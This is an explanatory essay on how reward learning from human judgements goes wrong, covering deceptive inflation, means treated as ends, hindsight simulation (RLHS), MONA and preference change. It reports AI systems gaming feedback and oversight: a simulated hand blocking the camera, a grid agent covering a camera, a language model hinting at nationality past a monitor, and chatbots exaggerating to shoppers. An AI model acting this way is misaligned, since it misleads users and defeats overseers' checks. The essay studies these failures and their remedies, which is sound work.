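A user who cares only about the finished desk, not how the robot tidied it, can still misjudge the result. The photograph may not show everything, the user may like the desk for what it will lead to, or its consequences may not have appeared yet. Random mistakes mostly average out over many answers, but these errors don't. A robot that learns from the answers will tend to seek out desks the user overrates.

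### Hidden facts

In 2017, researchers used people's judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. A learned reward that predicted people's answers perfectly would still have rewarded this, so it isn't classifier exploitation.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mention this case and work out what happens in general when people judge from incomplete observations. They assume that the user sees an observation $o$, such as a photograph, and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about which state $s$ lies behind it. For end states, the user's judgement then reflects the average utility

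$$u_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,u(s)$$

A learner that ignores the user's uncertainty treats this average as the utility of the actual state.

Suppose the robot can file some loose papers or push them behind the desk. Filed papers are worth 6 points and papers behind the desk −4, but the photograph shows a clear desk in both cases. A trusting user who sees a clear desk is 90% sure that the papers are filed, so they rate it at $0.9\times6-0.1\times4=5$. Filing fails one time in ten and leaves the papers in plain view, which is worth 0. Filing therefore earns an average rating of 4.5 and pushing the papers behind the desk earns 5, so the robot learns to push them behind the desk. The true averages are 5.4 for filing and −4 for pushing. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the robot improves how its work looks by making the user overestimate it.

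A suspicious user causes a different problem. If they are only 40% sure that a clear desk means filed papers, they rate it at 0. The robot can do better by spreading the papers over the desk in labelled piles, where the user can see every sheet. This is worth 3 points, so the user gets proof that nothing is missing but a worse desk. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

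One theorem covers the case where each state always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that looks best to the user but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss.

One remedy is to include the user's beliefs in the model of how they answer. This isn't always enough. Even if the designer knows that the trusting user is 90% sure, a rating of 5 shows only that

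$$0.9\,u(\text{filed})+0.1\,u(\text{behind the desk})=5$$

The true utilities, 6 and −4, satisfy this equation, but so do 4 and 14, and a robot that inferred 4 and 14 would push papers behind the desk on purpose. More ratings of the same photograph don't help the robot tell the two pairs apart, but rating an observation that changes the user's beliefs does. For example, if the photograph also shows how long the robot took, and the user thinks a very quick job is equally likely to mean either result, they rate a quickly cleared desk at 1. Only 6 and −4 fit both ratings.

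Lang and colleagues tested whether modelling the user's beliefs helps in four simulated cases where an agent installed software and the user saw only a log. Ordinary learning failed in all four. Modelling the user's beliefs led to the best policy in three, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the answers still left the utilities ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred utilities.

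Finding out what people believe is the harder problem, because beliefs differ between users and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a model of people's beliefs about features.

For a desk, it is easier to look more closely. Lang and colleagues mention mixing partial observations, which take little effort, with full ones, which take more. Suppose the trusting user looks behind the desk before one judgement in ten, and the robot can't predict which. Pushing papers there then earns an average of 4.1 and filing earns 4.6, so the robot learns to file, though the checks work only if the user knows where to look.

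### Means taken for ends

Users who can see everything may still rate a state by what they expect it to lead to. Suppose a user wants some letters posted. Stamped envelopes take up space on the desk, which makes it slightly worse than an empty desk, but the user rates it highly because the letters will soon be on their way. If the robot assumes the rating is only about the current state, it will wrongly learn that envelopes on the desk are good in themselves.

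In a single run, the robot may stop too soon. If the user rates the envelopes at 8 and posted letters at 10, and the robot loses 3 points for the effort of posting, it leaves the envelopes where they are. The damage can be greater when the robot works every day and receives a reward at the end of each day. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with three states, which could be the following.

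| State at the end of the day | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No letters to post | 0 | 0 |
| Stamped envelopes on the desk | −1 | 1 |
| Letters posted that day | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the robot has letters to prepare on only 1% of the days that start with an empty desk. If it posts them the day after preparing them, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 points a day. If it leaves the first batch on the desk forever, it earns −1 a day, the worst possible average. Under the learned reward, posting earns 0.21 points a day and leaving the envelopes earns 1, so the ranking is reversed. The learned reward is wrong by only 2 points in one state, but the robot can collect those points every day, while it can rarely post a letter.

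Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion as a mixture of reward and value. The value of a state is the total future reward that the best policy would earn from it, counted relative to that policy's long-run average. Envelopes on the desk have a low reward but a value about 18.6 points above an empty desk. If the learned reward is

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

then $\beta$ is the degree of confusion, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of 7% is enough to make the robot keep the envelopes forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait for the next opportunity is long enough.

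They also show that the standard method can learn value instead of reward. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same starting state, and choose according to the value of the state each step leads to. The standard method assumes they are choosing by reward, so with enough varied data it learns the value function plus a constant. These are in effect comparisons of two resulting states, so the result applies to end-state questions whenever the user thinks about what comes next. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

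A task is vulnerable when the robot can't often visit the states with high rewards but can often visit a state that has a high value and a reward well below average. Both conditions held in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value a patient's first brief success at resisting a compulsion. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could collect more reward by producing brief successes indefinitely.

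Their theorems about bad behaviour cover only the three-state example. They acknowledge that they haven't yet proved a general result, and that a reward learned in practice is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

The evidence, including the delivery-van experiment of Knox and colleagues, suggests that people judge by prospects. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between reward and prospects with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, but they suspect that most readers prefer the second. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge an unfinished sequence by imagining how it will probably continue.

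Training can partly change this habit. People whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had trained to count only the reward gained still leaned towards that rule in a new game, but training in regret had no such lasting effect.

Foresight does less harm when the user judges a decision instead of a state. Suppose the user says how far each of the robot's actions falls short of the best one. Posting the letters loses nothing, while leaving them for another day loses about 1.2 points, so the robot has no reason to wait. Researchers call this measure the advantage of an action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when a learner treats it as a reward. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary of the paper, a learner that does this with the exact advantage still finds the best policies, but learners that used an approximate advantage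 did poorly in tests.

Another remedy is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a model in which people judge a clip by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where it stops:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The learner fits both functions to the answers, and the robot then maximises only the reward. But if every question compares two end states, the answers depend only on $V$, so they don't determine how much of $V$ is reward. The designer could add questions about longer sequences, or specify the future: "Suppose the desk stayed like this for a month. Which would you rather have?" The user should then no longer value the envelopes for letters that will never go out. But they may still do so out of habit, and the 7% example shows that a little confusion can be enough to cause trouble.

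### Judging too early

Users who consider the consequences may predict them wrongly. Suppose a user gives a tidy desk 7 points with the laptop closed and 6 with it open. A backup is running on 30% of evenings, and if closing the laptop ruins it, the user loses 5 points. A closed laptop then averages 5.5 points, so the robot should leave it open if it can't tell whether a backup is running. But a user who judges the desk that same evening picks the closed laptop every time, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

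An AI system that talks to the user can make this worse by influencing what they expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers, who can't see all the features of a product before they buy it. If the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, the chatbot can earn a good rating by exaggerating. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has four steps:

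1. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome and then judges the chatbot's advice.
4. The chatbot trains on these judgements in the usual way.

The simulated outcome depends on what the user bought, not on what the chatbot claimed about it. A poor simulator makes the feedback less accurate, but it doesn't reward the chatbot for exaggerating.

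Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots with a language model playing the user. They scored the user's true utility as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the full point for the cheapest. With immediate feedback, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. When a model about a tenth of the size simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12.

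Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements, and then everyone rated their satisfaction again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
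| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate comes from whether buyers chose to return the product. The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so those ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

This was an easy case for hindsight. The researchers told participants what to look for, participants could ask only a few set questions, which the chatbots had answered in advance, and a single fact settled whether a purchase was good. The chatbots were also small models that are now old. Many consequences take longer to appear, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture a process with many stages. They prove that stopping the simulation after $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

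$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

### Approving a step before its outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, warn that rewarding outcomes creates another danger. A capable agent may learn a plan over several steps that produces a good-looking outcome in a way that its overseer wouldn't want and can't detect. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), chooses each action $a$ in state $s$ to maximise

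$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, their prediction of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick now that raises its reward later. Only the approval takes the future into account, and it must not depend on what actually happened.

In one test of MONA, an agent in a grid world earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run as soon as it detected a box going in. An ordinary reinforcement learner used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer had no reason to approve of it.

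Another test shows how hindsight can go wrong. A language model had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this. But when MONA's approval came from passing the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the result, the model again learned to hint at nationality.

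MONA also makes good use of judgements that would mislead an ordinary learner. Suppose the user rates envelopes on the desk 18.6 points above an empty desk, and posted letters 19.8 points above an empty desk. A robot that compares only its next steps will post the letters. It doesn't add up rewards over future days, so it can't accumulate points by leaving the envelopes on the desk.

A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn strategies whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Liang and colleagues address that problem.

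Hindsight is the better choice when a system gives a single piece of advice and an independent source can show what came of it. It would also suit the laptop example, if the robot can't influence the simulator and the user sees a simulation of the next morning before judging the desk. MONA is the better choice when an agent takes many steps and could interfere with the evidence of its success, as long as the overseer can recognise a sensible step. One example is an agent that invests a user's money and also writes the monthly statements. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, except where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They expected the reasons for using it to become stronger as agents got better at avoiding detection.

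### Preferences that change

Waiting for the consequences doesn't always improve a user's judgement, because living with a desk arrangement can change what the user wants. Suppose a user would rate two arrangements as follows.

| | Before trying either | After a month with A | After a month with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Arrangement B | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The user ends up preferring whichever arrangement the robot chose, so they will approve of either choice if they compare the arrangements later. Because the user's preferences differ between the two cases, the 8 and the 7 may not be on the same scale, and the higher number isn't enough reason to pick A.

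*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how such changes happen. People's preferences shape their behaviour, which in turn creates new preferences. People tend to like activities they find easy, and their surroundings influence both what they do and what they become good at. A user who has practised finding things in arrangement B may come to like it because it has become easy to use.

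A robot that earns a reward for the user's satisfaction a month later can therefore succeed by improving the desk or by changing the user. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference concerns which preferences to have, such as wanting to become someone who likes a clear desk. A preference-change preference concerns how one's preferences form. A user may be happy to get used to a new arrangement through practice, but object if the robot quietly makes the old one inconvenient. The robot could ask about both kinds before it rearranges anything. The answers don't settle every conflict, and Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

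In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a utility function discards those reasons. A user's preference for a desk with the papers put away doesn't show whether they want it to look neat or to keep visitors from reading confidential letters. A robot that knew the reason could predict what the user would want if no visitors were coming or a lockable drawer were available. They also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale, and that aligning a system with one person's rewards treats preferences as fixed, complete, and independent of context and other people.

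These objections matter less for a tidying robot than for a general assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and most people will trade off a stacked pile of papers against a closed laptop. For a general assistant, they propose standards that fit its social role and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. An assistant that handles a user's correspondence would then keep a colleague's letters confidential even if the user would enjoy the gossip. Someone still has to judge whether a result meets the standard, but they would choose the result a good assistant would have left rather than the one they prefer.
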